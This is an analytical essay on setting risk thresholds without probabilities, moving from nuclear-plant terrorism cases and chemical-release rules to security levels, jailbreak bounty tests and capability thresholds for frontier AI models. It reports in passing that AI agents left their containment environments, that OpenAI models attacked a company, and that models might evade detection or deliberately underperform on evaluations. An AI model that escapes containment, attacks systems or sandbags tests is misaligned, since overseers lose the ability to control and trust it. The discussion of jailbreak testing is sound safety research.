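In 2002 the local group San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace and others asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to study what a terrorist attack would do to a proposed storage facility for used nuclear fuel at the Diablo Canyon plant in California. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to examine the environmental effects of major decisions before making them. The NRC refused to do the study. It argued, among other reasons, that an attack was too far removed from the licensing decision, and that the analysis would probably be meaningless because nobody could determine how likely an attack was.

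In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against the NRC. Judge Thomas wrote that the NRC could assess the likely weapons, the site's weak points and the possible releases without a numerical probability. It was already doing such work for its security programme. He concluded, "Precise quantification is therefore beside the point". This seems right, because the amount of radiation a given attack would release does not depend on how often attacks happen.

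However, likelihood still matters under the ruling. The agency has to study the consequences only if the risk is "not insignificant", and it can ignore effects that are "remote and highly speculative". Someone therefore has to judge whether the likelihood is above a rough minimum, even if they can't give a figure. Thomas relied partly on the agency's behaviour, since it had begun a "top to bottom" security review after the September 2001 attacks while telling the court that such attacks were too remote to study. The review is good evidence that the NRC took the threat seriously, but it doesn't establish that an attack was likely, because a regulator can sensibly guard against an improbable event if the loss would be large enough.

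The NRC also objected that the group was asking for a worst-case analysis, which the law no longer required. The court replied that the group wanted an analysis of the range of effects an attack would probably have, rather than the most extreme one imaginable. It did not tell the agency what to conclude or whether to license the storage facility. The NRC then produced a supplementary assessment, and the same court rejected the group's challenge to it (Thomas 2011, in *San Luis Obispo Mothers v. NRC*). In *SDNBCC v. USDOD* (2016), the Ninth Circuit applied the 2006 ruling to a Navy site in downtown San Diego and found that the Navy had done enough.

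The Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, decided otherwise in a case about renewing the Oyster Creek nuclear plant's licence. The state wanted the NRC to study an aircraft attack. Judge Roth (2009), in *New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, gave two separate reasons for refusing. First, the link between renewing a licence and a terrorist attack was not close enough for the law to apply. Second, the NRC had already studied severe accidents and concluded that sabotage would do no more damage, and the state had offered no evidence against this. Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009) noted that the two appeals courts now disagreed.

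Roth's second reason uses the accident as an upper limit on the damage from an attack. If the NRC was right about that limit, an emergency plan that can handle the accident can also handle the release from an attack, although responders might have to deal with armed attackers too. But a limit on severity doesn't show how often the harm happens. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plant has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a severe accident each year and a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack that does the same damage. Including attacks makes a release eleven times as likely, even though no release is any worse. New Jersey had also asked the NRC to consider ways of limiting the damage from an aircraft attack, and whether those would be worth their cost depends on the combined probability.

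It is unclear how much of the 2006 ruling will survive. Thomas had cited a White House council's regulations on worst-case analysis, but the council rescinded them in April 2025, according to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Sweeping NEPA Overhaul* (2026). In July 2026 the NRC proposed narrowing its environmental reviews, in what it called the most comprehensive update to its review rules in decades (NRC, 2026). The reviews would still cover radiation and security, but not effects at the end of a lengthy causal chain. The two courts had disagreed about whether a terrorist attack is that kind of effect.

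### A chemical release that reaches nobody

The Environmental Protection Agency's Risk Management Program rule requires US chemical plants to carry out the single-tank analysis. The agency uses the result to decide how much else the operator must do.

For a toxic gas, the operator generally assumes that the whole contents of the tank escape in ten minutes, in a light wind and stable air that keep the gas concentrated. It then calculates how far the gas would travel before it became too thin to cause serious harm. If that distance is shorter than the distance to the nearest home, school, workplace or park outside the site, the process can qualify for the least strict of three programme levels. The operator must still report the analysis and coordinate with local emergency services, but it doesn't need the accident-prevention programme that the other two levels require.

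Suppose gas from a failed tank would reach 300 metres and the nearest house is 500 metres away. If the model is right, the release would not seriously harm anyone outside the site, however often tanks fail. If the gas would reach 800 metres, the operator has to do more, but the analysis doesn't show how much is worth spending to make a leak less likely. Even in the 300-metre case, a release could kill workers beside the tank without crossing the fence, and a developer could later build houses 200 metres away, within reach of the gas.

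A process can't qualify for the lightest programme if an accident there in the past five years released a regulated chemical and killed or injured someone off the site. This is a sensible protection against a bad model, since a real injury is stronger evidence than a calculation that nobody could be hurt.

### Security levels for AI models

Companies that develop AI need to protect their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, 2024) defines five security levels by the class of attacker that each should probably stop, and illustrates each class with the people, time and money it could devote to one operation.

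| Security level | Attackers it should probably stop | People and time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking organisations | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million |
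| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion |

These levels serve much the same purpose as a design-basis threat. A developer that claims level 3 can test its systems against ten skilled people with several months and $1 million, without estimating how many criminal groups will attack. If the systems hold, the developer has some evidence that they would withstand criminals but very little that they would withstand states, just as passing the test against the 12-minute intruders gave no assurance about the 7-minute ones.

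AI developers have adopted the approach in different ways. When Anthropic applied stricter security to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it aimed to stop organised criminals, terrorists and most other thieves, but not sophisticated insiders or the state hacking programmes most able to target the company. Google DeepMind recommended RAND's security levels based on a model's abilities in the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, from level 2 for some dangerous abilities up to level 4 for a model that could automate AI research.

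Similarly, the US Department of Energy has long planned for stronger attackers at sites that hold nuclear weapons than at sites where attackers could only release radiation, because a stolen or detonated weapon would do far more harm. Greater potential harm is a good reason to plan for a stronger attacker, but two models that could do equal harm may still need different protection if a hostile state wants only one of them.

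The classes can also go out of date. When RAND described what one person could do with $10,000, that person had to do most of the work or pay someone else to do it. A model like the one that attacked AISI's simulated company network can now do some of that work. If such models become cheap to use, the same $10,000 will buy a stronger attack, and a system that once passed at level 2 could fail even though its defences haven't changed. The developer would need to repeat the test with updated attackers. Tests against outside thieves may also miss threats from inside, such as the AI agents that in 2026 left the test environments meant to contain them.

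### How much effort does it take to misuse a model?

A person who wants harmful help from an AI model may not need to steal the model, because the developer offers it to the public. To prevent misuse, developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that check questions and answers. In a safeguard evaluation, testers try to get past these protections, ideally with the same skill, time and money as the attackers the developer worries about.

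A developer might specify an attacker with a biology degree, no experience of evading safeguards, 40 hours and $1,000. If testers like this usually need 100 hours to get past the safeguards, the safeguards probably hold against that attacker. They would still fail against an experienced attacker with the same 40 hours if experienced testers need only 10. This works like the timing test, but the time varies much more between people, so the developer should look at the quickest testers as well as the average.

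Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic reported a large test of a model's safeguards in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They offered rewards to anyone who could find a single method that made the protected model answer ten forbidden questions in full. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. However, this early version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic then opened a more usable version to the public for about a week. Four of the 339 participants got through all eight stages, one of them with a single general method.

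The safeguards, the participants and the task all changed between the two tests, so the second result doesn't contradict the first. It does show that a pass may not hold under different conditions. The number of attackers matters too, and many more people can try to misuse a public AI model than could attack a nuclear plant. Suppose each attacker of a specified kind has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past the safeguards. If ten people try, there is about a 1 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. If 10,000 try, about ten will succeed. A developer could reasonably call the safeguards strong enough against one attacker and still expect several successes a year, so it needs to estimate the number of attempts to know how much misuse to expect.

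Attackers can also share what they find. An expert might spend 500 hours on a method that a beginner then copies in five minutes, so a test with beginners alone could make the safeguards look much stronger than they are. The best reply is that a developer can watch for misuse, ban accounts and repair the safeguards once it learns of the method, whereas guards at a nuclear plant have to stop an attack while it is under way. This argument is strong if the harm requires months of continued help from the model, but much weaker if one good answer is enough to cause it.

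### How strong an attacker should the test assume?

Whoever chooses the attacker for a sufficiency test has to consider likelihood and cost. GAO's audit shows how the NRC did this in 2003. The NRC's threat specialists looked at what terrorists had done around the world, how often they had used each weapon and how easily they could obtain it. The final rule contains no probabilities, but the specialists made a judgement about probability when they decided against assuming a larger group of attackers, partly because the authorities would be more likely to discover a large group before it struck.

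The specialists then showed a draft to the nuclear industry, whose trade body objected to the proposed vehicle bomb. It said that such a large bomb was improbable, that police would probably detect it, and that some plants didn't have enough land to keep a vehicle far enough away. The specialists reduced the bomb to the size the industry had proposed and dropped some of the weapons it had objected to. NRC officials said they had based the changes on further analysis and on what was reasonable to require. The auditors thought the process at least made it look as though the industry had influenced the assessment of the threat.

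The commissioners removed two more weapons, one found in hidden stores in the United States and the other seen in captured terrorist training videos. One commissioner thought these weapons were typical of an "enemy of the United States", which the government, not a private company, should defend against. Another wanted to know whether private guards could reasonably be expected to stop them. GAO accepted that commissioners should consider such matters, but found they had no explicit criteria for what was reasonable, and recommended writing some. NRC officials replied that detailed criteria would limit the commissioners' discretion.

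Such criteria could draw on the break-even formula. For one weapon in the draft, the industry estimated initial costs of $1 million to $7 million per site and running costs of up to $2 million a year. Across the 65 sites, the running costs could reach $130 million a year. Suppose a successful attack with the weapon would cause a $100 billion loss and the new defences would stop every such attack. The expected savings would then exceed the running costs if attackers would otherwise succeed with this weapon somewhere in the country more than about once in 770 years. The commissioners could disagree with those figures, but they would have to say which ones they rejected. If they decided that the army should deal with the weapon instead, someone would still have to test whether soldiers could arrive in time.

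According to the Cabinet Office's *Conventional attack*, British nuclear sites must demonstrate that they can defeat "very advanced attacks", and the law requires planning for scenarios far beyond a reasonable worst case. The government calls its own scenario, an attack that spreads radiation beyond the site, extremely unlikely. Planning for it can still make sense because the harm would be so great, but someone has to choose how advanced an attack the sites must be able to defeat.

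The NRC reopened the argument over security at US nuclear plants in June 2026, when it proposed to rewrite its rules. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) said the changes would let owners greatly weaken their plants' protection and were meant simply to save them money. Saving money is a legitimate aim if a requirement costs more than it is worth. To show that it does, the NRC would need to estimate how much more likely successful attacks would become without it. The NRC can't get that estimate from a plant's record of passing mock attacks.

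AI developers face the same choice when they decide between RAND's levels. Suppose a developer could spend an extra $200 million a year to protect its weights against state hackers, which would cut the chance that a serious attempt succeeds from 80 to 20 per cent. If a theft would cause a $10 billion loss, the extra security is worth buying if states would make a serious attempt more than once every 30 years. If the loss would be $100 billion, one attempt every 300 years is enough. Testing could help confirm the 80 and 20 per cent figures, but the developer would still have to judge how often a state would try.

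## What can an AI capability threshold decide without a probability?

With a capability threshold, an AI developer can decide when to add safeguards without estimating how often people will try to misuse its model. But whoever sets the threshold needs some idea of that frequency to judge whether the threshold is too high or too low.

To set a threshold, the developer starts with a harm scenario, such as a person with basic scientific training making a known biological weapon. The developer then works out what a model would have to do to help that person, such as spotting mistakes in laboratory work, and testers check whether the model can do it. If the model can, or if the tests are inconclusive, the developer applies safeguards that it promised in advance. A separate sufficiency test assesses whether those safeguards would work.

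Suppose a developer promises stricter safeguards for any model that solves at least 60 of 100 laboratory problems. A model that solves 72 has crossed the threshold, whether two people or two thousand would use it to attempt an attack. But the developer needs a probability estimate to choose the threshold. At 40, it might pay for safeguards on models that add almost no danger, and at 80 it might release dangerous models without them. It has to compare the cost of the safeguards with the harm they would avert, and that harm depends on how many people would attempt an attack.

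### Limiting risk or limiting ability

A developer could also limit risk directly by setting a risk threshold, which is a limit on the acceptable combination of likelihood and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a rule that the chance of cybercriminals using a model to cause a certain amount of damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points.

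Aviation and nuclear regulators already use limits on how often serious failures should occur. Under US aviation guidance, a failure that would bring down an airliner should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one core damage accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Engineers can check a design against these figures partly by combining the failure rates of its parts, but AI developers have no similar data to predict what criminals will do with a new model.

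Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because people care about a model's abilities mainly for the harm they could lead to. People also set a risk threshold before they estimate a particular model's risk, which makes it harder to choose a limit that suits a product about to go on sale. If a regulator sets the limit, companies can look for cheaper ways to meet it, and the regulator doesn't have to prescribe safeguards that may soon be outdated. A common limit can also help a company divide its safety budget consistently between dangers, though Koessler and colleagues accept that risk estimates alone could do this.

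"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" recommends that companies set risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. Its main argument against using risk thresholds directly is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably enough. If the estimates improve, risk thresholds could play a more direct part.

One objection is that a risk estimate too poor to decide what to do with a model may also be too poor to decide where to put a threshold. Whether that matters depends on how much the threshold moves when the estimate changes.

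### How much uplift is too much?

Suppose 20 groups a year try to make a biological weapon without AI, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of succeeding. The expected number of successes is 20 × 0.001 = 0.02 a year, or one every 50 years. A government decides that AI may add at most 0.01 successes a year, or one a century. The limit is then 0.03 successes a year in total, which would be reached if AI multiplied each group's chance of success by 1.5. Uplift is this increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with their chance using the tools they already have.

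If the baseline is ten times higher, at 0.2 successes a year, the same limit allows a total of 0.21, and AI may multiply each group's chance by only 1.05. In general, if N is the number of attempts a year, p is the chance that each succeeds without AI, and Δ is the permitted rise in successes, the largest permitted uplift is:

u = 1 + Δ / (N × p)

A model that multiplies the chance by 1.2 is within the limit at the lower baseline and well over it at the higher one. Tests of the model can't show which baseline is right.

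The government could have set a relative limit instead, such as a 50 per cent rise. That would allow 0.01 extra successful attacks a year at the lower baseline but 0.1 at the higher one, so the limit would be looser where attacks were already more common. Koessler and colleagues prefer an absolute limit, which seems right because an extra attack does the same damage however many others there are.

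The formula assumes that AI doesn't change the number of attempts. If easy access to a model encouraged ten more groups a year to try, the total would reach the limit (30 × 0.001 = 0.03) even if no group became better at making weapons. A developer that tests only uplift would miss this increase in risk.

The example also helps answer the objection to Koessler and colleagues. If experts can say only that the baseline is between 0.02 and 0.2 successes a year, the permitted uplift is a factor of between 1.05 and 1.5. Across that whole range, a model that triples a group's chance of success is over the limit, and one that multiplies it by 1.02 is within it. The developer needs a better estimate only for models in between, or it can use 1.05 to be safe. If the experts' range were much wider, however, more models would fall in between, and always using the strictest figure could restrict more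 models than necessary.

### Why testers measure something else

Uplift would be very hard to measure directly, because no one could run the trial needed. To tell a success rate of 0.1 per cent from one of 0.15 per cent, a standard trial would need nearly 80,000 people trying to make a weapon with the model and the same number trying without it.

Testers measure single steps of an attack rather than the whole attack. If 20 per cent of people complete a harmless laboratory task without the model and 30 per cent complete it with the model, a trial with about 300 people in each group would probably detect the difference. But to estimate the uplift for a whole attack from that result, an analyst has to make assumptions about every other step.

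*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) divides a biological attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection. As in the event tree for bioterrorism, the chances at each stage multiply. A model that guarantees success at the planning stage can at most double a group's overall chance if half of all groups already get through that stage, but could raise it tenfold if only one in ten does. Two models with the same test score could therefore give very different uplift, depending on how hard attackers find the step without AI.

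Anterola and colleagues point out that most tests measure knowledge and planning. No agreed tests measure how much AI helps with the later stages, which depend more on physical work and practical skill. Attackers may also have several routes through a stage. If two independent ways of getting materials each have a 10 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 19 per cent, so an analyst who considers only one route will underestimate the danger.

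They concluded that the evidence on biological weapons is too limited to support a numerical threshold. A developer can still set one as a precaution, but it can't show that the threshold corresponds to any particular level of risk.

### What counts as severe, and what counts as significant?

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of twelve published company safety policies. The table compares four companies' descriptions of severe harm and the lower of each company's thresholds for weapons. The wording for Anthropic and Google DeepMind comes from Anterola and colleagues, OpenAI's from its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), and Meta's from its February 2025 framework.

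| Company | Severe harm | A model crosses the threshold if it can | Words used in place of a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (April 2026) | "Catastrophic damages" | Help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical or biological weapons | "Significantly", "serious potential" |
| OpenAI (May 2026) | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Help novices create known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | "Meaningful" |
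| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | "Severe scale" | Give people with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm | "Expected harm" |
| Meta (February 2025) | Devastating, large-scale and possibly irreversible harm to humanity | Bring people much closer to carrying out a catastrophic threat scenario | "Significant", "plausible" |

Of the four, only OpenAI gives figures for severe harm. Its $1 billion figure is far below the "hundreds of billions of dollars" that the company's 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* used to define catastrophic risk. OpenAI wrote the 2026 document to meet legal requirements and keeps a separate Preparedness Framework for its own decisions, which may define catastrophic risk differently. Two people at the company who are asked about "catastrophic" harm could therefore have in mind losses that differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

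None of the four gives a number for likelihood. "Significantly" and "meaningful" describe uplift, but the example with 20 groups shows why the likelihood matters too. An uplift of 1.5 sounds significant when described as a 50 per cent increase, but less so when described as one extra success a century. Meta included a catastrophe in its framework only if it could identify a plausible way for it to happen, which is a rough judgement about likelihood, like the one used to choose a worst credible case.

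Google DeepMind's wording is the closest to a risk threshold, because expected harm is likelihood multiplied by severity. But without a figure for "severe scale", an outsider can't calculate when a model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI reports that it estimates the probability and severity of weapons, cyber and loss-of-control risks, although its risk tiers describe only what a model can do.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept. The highest overall score was Anthropic's 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. The scores measure written commitments rather than what companies do, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.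 Still, Stelling and colleagues argue convincingly that a company that doesn't state a limit accepts some level of risk anyway when it chooses its safeguards, and that outsiders can't easily see what that level is or whether it has gone up.

Vague wording lets a company avoid committing too early to an exact figure, which may turn out to be a bad one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has described the task as preparing for "capabilities and risks that have not yet emerged". But a company could publish a provisional figure and explain any later change. If the threshold instead relies on words such as "significantly", the company can reinterpret it without changing the text. Such wording also makes the threshold hard to enforce. If a developer violates its own framework, California can fine it up to $1 million, but it's unclear what would count as violating a threshold worded this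 way.

Whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on what it is compared with. OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices with the tools available in 2021, while Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors. Suppose each new model makes attackers 10 per cent more likely to succeed than the best model already on the market. Each increase looks insignificant, but after ten releases attackers are 2.6 times as likely to succeed as they were at the start. A developer that measures from a fixed year would notice the full increase.

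Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object to companies choosing these limits at all. They argue that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over decisions about acceptable risk that belong to democratic processes, and have replaced established safety methods with poorly defined ones. Their main concern is military AI, which they want held to the existing standards for defence and other safety-critical systems. Koessler and colleagues also think regulators are the most legitimate people to set risk thresholds, so the disagreement is mostly about what should happen until regulators set them. An established limit on equipment failure is useful for an AI system that controls a weapon, but it can't be used to estimate how many more people might attempt a biological attack. A regulator would lack that data just as a developer does.

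### Thresholds for loss of control

For loss of control, OpenAI's framework has a middle tier for models that can reliably evade detection in many kinds of test, and a top tier for models so stealthy that monitoring can't reliably rule out that they are escaping human control. A model with those abilities might deliberately do badly when testers look for them, a problem that weapons thresholds mostly avoid. A low score is then weaker evidence than a low score on a laboratory task from a person trying their best. OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory, apart from the risks of a model improving itself.

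For AI systems that automate AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold that doesn't require a harm scenario. An auditor would measure how quickly AI is improving, establish the usual trend, and check whether a new model breaks it. The auditor wouldn't have to guess how automated research might lead to disaster. But faster progress could bring better medicines as well as more dangerous models, so a break in the trend is a reason to investigate, not a measure of harm.

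OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* in November 2026 as a starting point for shared safety standards. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. To decide how strict those limits should be, someone would have to weigh the benefits of more capable systems against the chance that people lose control of them.

### Could every company use the same cyber threshold?

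In April 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had models with similar abilities, but the companies had different rules. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI treated the model as having reached its High threshold for cyber capability. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts in the later test, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold because the company had dropped that category in February.

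Anterola and colleagues suggest a minimum that would have applied to both. A company would have to add safeguards once a model's rate of completing the whole attack was distinguishable from zero, measured with a fixed test setup and limit on how much text the model could process. The limit matters because models get further in the attack when they can process more text. No model released before 2026 had completed the attack, so they regard the first completion as a real change in what AI can do.

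To avoid relying on a single lucky run, they would require the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero. But with the method they chose, one success is always enough to meet this requirement. One completion in ten attempts, for instance, gives a lower end of 0.25 per cent. A company that wanted protection against luck would need a higher minimum. If the lower end had to be above 5 per cent, for example, a model would need at least 3 completions in 10 attempts, so Mythos Preview would have crossed the threshold and GPT-5.5 would not.

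Ten failures in a row would not show that a model lacks an ability. To be 95 per cent confident that the model's success rate is below 1 per cent, testers would need around 300 attempts without a success. Choosing how many attempts are enough is a decision about probability, but it concerns whether the model has the ability, not how often criminals would use it.

Anterola and colleagues argue that their minimum doesn't depend on any estimate of harm, and an auditor could indeed apply it without one. But nobody defended the simulated network, and success there doesn't show that safeguards are worth their cost at that point rather than earlier or later.

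They also estimated the harm by multiplying the number of attacks by the chance of success and the damage from each successful attack. Starting from about $500 billion a year in cybercrime losses, they calculated that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview could add $67.9 billion a year. They chose many of the inputs themselves and present the result as an illustration. Current losses could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, which would put the extra harm between roughly $14 billion and $136 billion. That whole range is above the $1 billion figure they took from California's law for comparison. Their main estimate would have to be 68 times too high for the true figure to fall below $1 billion.

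However, California's $1 billion is for a single incident, while the estimate is a yearly total, 73 per cent of which comes from common crimes such as phishing. Without those crimes the total is still about $18 billion, but many smaller losses can also produce a large total. A thousand frauds that cost $1 million each would add $1 billion to it without any single incident being that large. A company whose harm scenario is a single very large attack could therefore accept the estimate and still not know whether that attack had become more likely.

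### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

A model reaches Critical, OpenAI's highest cyber threshold, if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, after several days of testing its unreleased model Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level of ability. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how the company had paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and had begun monitoring the model's actions during training and testing. This fit OpenAI's general policy of treating a model as having crossed a threshold when it can't show that the model hasn't.

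The August decision set the controls that applied while the tests continued, without determining whether Astra had the ability. OpenAI gave no probability that it did. This is often reasonable for a temporary measure. Suppose the controls cost $50 million and would avert an average loss of $1 billion if the ability is present. They are worth having if the chance that it is present exceeds 5 per cent, so people who put that chance at 10 per cent and at 90 per cent can agree to act.

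Such caution can still be burdensome. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitored, and reported that securing its research systems caused great cost and delay. OpenAI took some of these measures in response to an earlier incident in which other OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face. The longer such measures last, the more it matters whether the chance is 1 per cent or 50 per cent.

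On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100 per cent on a test that involved writing attacks for known software flaws. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, the company built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-protected browser to run commands on the computer, and gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account.

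This established that Astra needed the safeguards for Critical models, both during development and before release. OpenAI did not need to know how many criminals would try to use the model, but it had to judge how far its results applied to other targets, because the threshold refers to "many" critical systems and the expert tests it described involved a browser and an operating system. Its conclusion seems fair, since a model that can attack both can probably attack other software too, but a company that wanted to avoid the designation could have read "many" more strictly. The designation does not show that the safeguards reduced the risk enough for release, which OpenAI also claimed.

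OpenAI said in August that it would change its Preparedness Framework to cover training and deployment together. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that by November, a model had to pass one safety review before moving from research to employee use and another before public release. The company had also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Capability test results can be part of a safety case, but judging whether the risk is acceptable still involves asking how likely the harm is.

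### Anthropic's two weapons thresholds

A model reaches Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical or biological weapons. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can significantly help more capable groups, such as expert teams with moderate resources, make weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as having reached CB-1 in May 2025, as a precaution, and kept that position for Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. It found that Opus 4.7 had not reached CB-2. It came to the same conclusions about Claude Opus 5.5, which it launched in September 2026.

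The precautionary finding for CB-1 was enough to decide that the safeguards for that level should stay in place, but it didn't establish how much a model helps. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic wrote of Opus 4.7 that it was hard to be confident whether a model passes this threshold. Anthropic can act without knowing, as OpenAI did in August, if it is willing to accept the burden of safeguards that might turn out to be unnecessary.

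The CB-2 finding depends much more on how Anthropic interprets its own words. The company accepted that, if the wording is read literally, Opus 4.7 and "many models already" give significant help to people working on new weapons of this kind. It decided that this reading didn't match the risks the policy was meant to address, and said it would probably revise the wording. Anthropic may well be right, since almost any good scientific assistant saves an expert some time. But the tests alone did not decide the finding, because Anthropic first had to judge how much help would make a catastrophe appreciably more likely.

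Its policy is nearly explicit about this. It calls for a compelling argument that there is "no significant increase in likelihood" of individuals or small teams causing catastrophic harm, rather than naming a test score in advance. A developer can make that argument without a precise probability if, for instance, the model fails at tasks that any attacker would need help with. If the model succeeds at those tasks, the developer has to explain why the likelihood would still hardly rise, which requires some estimate of who would try and what other obstacles they would face.

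## Does releasing an AI model require a probability of harm?

A developer that knows which safeguards a model needs still has to decide whether to release it. It has to check that the safeguards are in place and work well enough, which requires only a scenario. It then has to judge whether the residual risk, meaning the likelihood and severity of the harm that remains despite the safeguards, is acceptable, and someone has to decide whether the model's benefits are worth that risk. Both judgements usually need an estimate of likelihood, at least as a range.

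Suppose a company wants to sell a model that finds flaws in software. Its policy requires the model's filters to hold off a skilled attacker for more than 40 hours, and its fastest tester takes 60 hours to get past them. The filters meet that standard regardless of how many criminals try, but the residual risk depends on that number. If 5,000 criminals try each year, the filters stop 99 per cent of them, and each of the other 50 causes an extra $1 million of losses, the residual risk is $50 million a year. If 500,000 try, it is $5 billion.

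If the model brings its users $500 million a year in benefits, the break-even point is 50,000 attempts. A company that is confident there will be fewer than 20,000 doesn't need a better estimate. But the company earns money from the release while other people suffer most of the losses, so it has a reason to underestimate the number of attempts.

### When a release needs no estimate

As with the weapons thresholds, a developer can rule out a harm if the model fails at a step that every attacker would need help with.

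This argument is only as reliable as the tests behind it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends assessing the whole AI system, including its tools and interfaces, because people use models as part of such systems. A model that fails at a task in a chat window may succeed once it can search the web and run programs. Two abilities that are harmless separately may also be dangerous together, so testers who examine each one separately can miss the danger.

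An estimate is also unnecessary when a safer option costs very little compared with the loss it could prevent. Suppose that on the day before a launch, testers find a phrase that switches off the model's filters. Fixing the fault would delay the launch by a day and cost $100,000. If someone could use the phrase to cause a $1 billion loss, the fix is worth its cost as long as the chance of that loss is above 1 in 10,000. People who disagree widely about the danger can still agree to wait a day if they all think the chance is higher than that.

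A developer may need a less precise estimate of the probability of harm if it can reverse the release. Suppose a model would bring $1 billion a year in benefits, and the harm is equally likely to be $200 million or $2 billion a year. If the developer publishes the model's weights, it can't take them back, and the average first-year result is a loss of $100 million. If it keeps the weights on its own computers, learns the true level of harm after a month and withdraws the model if the harm is high, the average result is a gain of about $358 million.

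Being able to reverse a release helps most with frequent harms such as fraud, where a month of records is informative, and much less with a rare catastrophe. If a model adds a 1 per cent yearly chance of a pandemic, the company will learn almost nothing from the first month, because it will almost certainly pass without a pandemic.

### Estimating harm in six steps

For the remaining cases, researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, have proposed a way to estimate the harm. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use this formula:

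risk = frequency of attempts × probability of success × harm from each success

For misuse, the method splits the frequency into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes. A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, including a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized firm.

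The first step is to choose the scenarios. In one example, combining types of attacker, target and method gave 560 possibilities, far too many to analyse. The nine scenarios in the cyber report range from an amateur who redirects a company's invoice payments to state spies who steal missile designs. For a release decision, the chosen scenarios have to represent a large share of the total risk.

In the second step, analysts break each scenario into parts that experts can estimate. In the ransomware scenario, a gang of about ten people enters through a flaw in a firm's web application, copies the firm's data and then encrypts it. The analysts multiply the stages' probabilities together, as in the event tree for bioterrorism.

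The third step is to estimate the risk with little or no AI. For ransomware, Murray and colleagues used surveys, police reports and security companies' figures, and calculated:

10 gangs × 200 attacks each a year × 0.064 chance of success × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The $0.8 million is the sum of an average of $650,000 for the firm's recovery and an average of $165,000 for the ransom, assuming 30 per cent of victims pay about $550,000.

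In the fourth step, the analysts used two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) as evidence of what AI can do. One consists of hacking puzzles and the other of real software flaws. Trials with people would be more informative, but they are expensive and soon out of date.

The fifth step links the benchmarks to the formula. Experts suppose that a certain task is the hardest a model can reliably do, and estimate how many gangs would attack with its help, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would cause. For each estimate, they give a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. They then discuss and revise their answers, in a version of the Delphi method.

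Finally, a computer draws values from the experts' ranges many thousands of times and calculates the yearly loss each time, which gives a spread of possible losses.

### A range from $9 million to $1.7 billion

The table shows the results for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. The figures in brackets run from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the simulated values.

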